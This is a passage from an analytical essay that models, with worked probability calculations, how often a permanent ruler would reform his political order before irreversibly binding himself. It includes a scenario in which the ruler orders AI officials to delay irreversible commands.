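| Reform 1%, for ever; no self-binding | 37% of orders unreformed after 100 years, 0.004% after 1,000 |
| Reform 1%, irreversible self-binding 4% | Reform comes first in 20% of cases |
| Reform starts at 2% and decays continuously at 5% a year; no self-binding | About 67% never reform |
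| Reform starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year; irreversible self-binding 4% | Reform comes first in about 27% of cases |

The first row comes from multiplying 0.99 by itself 100 or 1,000 times. This assumes the chance never changes. Finnveden and colleagues use the same reasoning in the opposite direction, pointing out that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. The first row also assumes that every ruler has the same chance and that reforms last. If a secure ruler also had a 1% chance each year of cancelling the reform, the order would be reformed only half the time in the long run.

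The second row uses the formula r/(r + c) from the earlier race between opening an order and closing it permanently, which here gives 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. This figure depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both were ten times smaller, reform would still come first in 20% of cases, but reform and closure would both take longer. At the rates shown, half of all orders would have either reformed or closed within about 14 years, so most rulers would never get the centuries of reflection that Herd expects to improve them. The 20% figure also depends on self-binding being irreversible. If rulers could undo it, they would get further chances to reform.

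The third row involves no self-binding. The chance of reform halves about every 14 years, so its sum over all future years is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. The share of orders that never reform is therefore e^−0.4, or 67%. Almost all the reforms that ever happen come in the first 60 years, and an ageless ruler's remaining millennia add very few. We would expect roughly this pattern if rulers become more committed to their own formula over time, as chief executives seem to. The result depends on the chance falling all the way to zero. If it settled at even 0.01% a year, every order would eventually reform, although it would take about 7,000 years for half of the remaining orders to do so.

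The fourth row is closest to Herd's view that rulers improve with time. More than 99% of orders would reform within a century without self-binding, but with it about 73% close before they reform, because the ruler is most likely to bind himself in the early years, when he has reflected least. Herd's optimism therefore depends on rulers leaving their options open long enough to improve.

A ruler could arrange this by first ordering his AI officials to refuse any irreversible command for fifty years, including a command to cancel the delay. If rulers like the one in the second row did this, about 39% would reform during that time, and a fifth of the rest would reform later. Reform would then come first in about 52% of cases instead of 20%.
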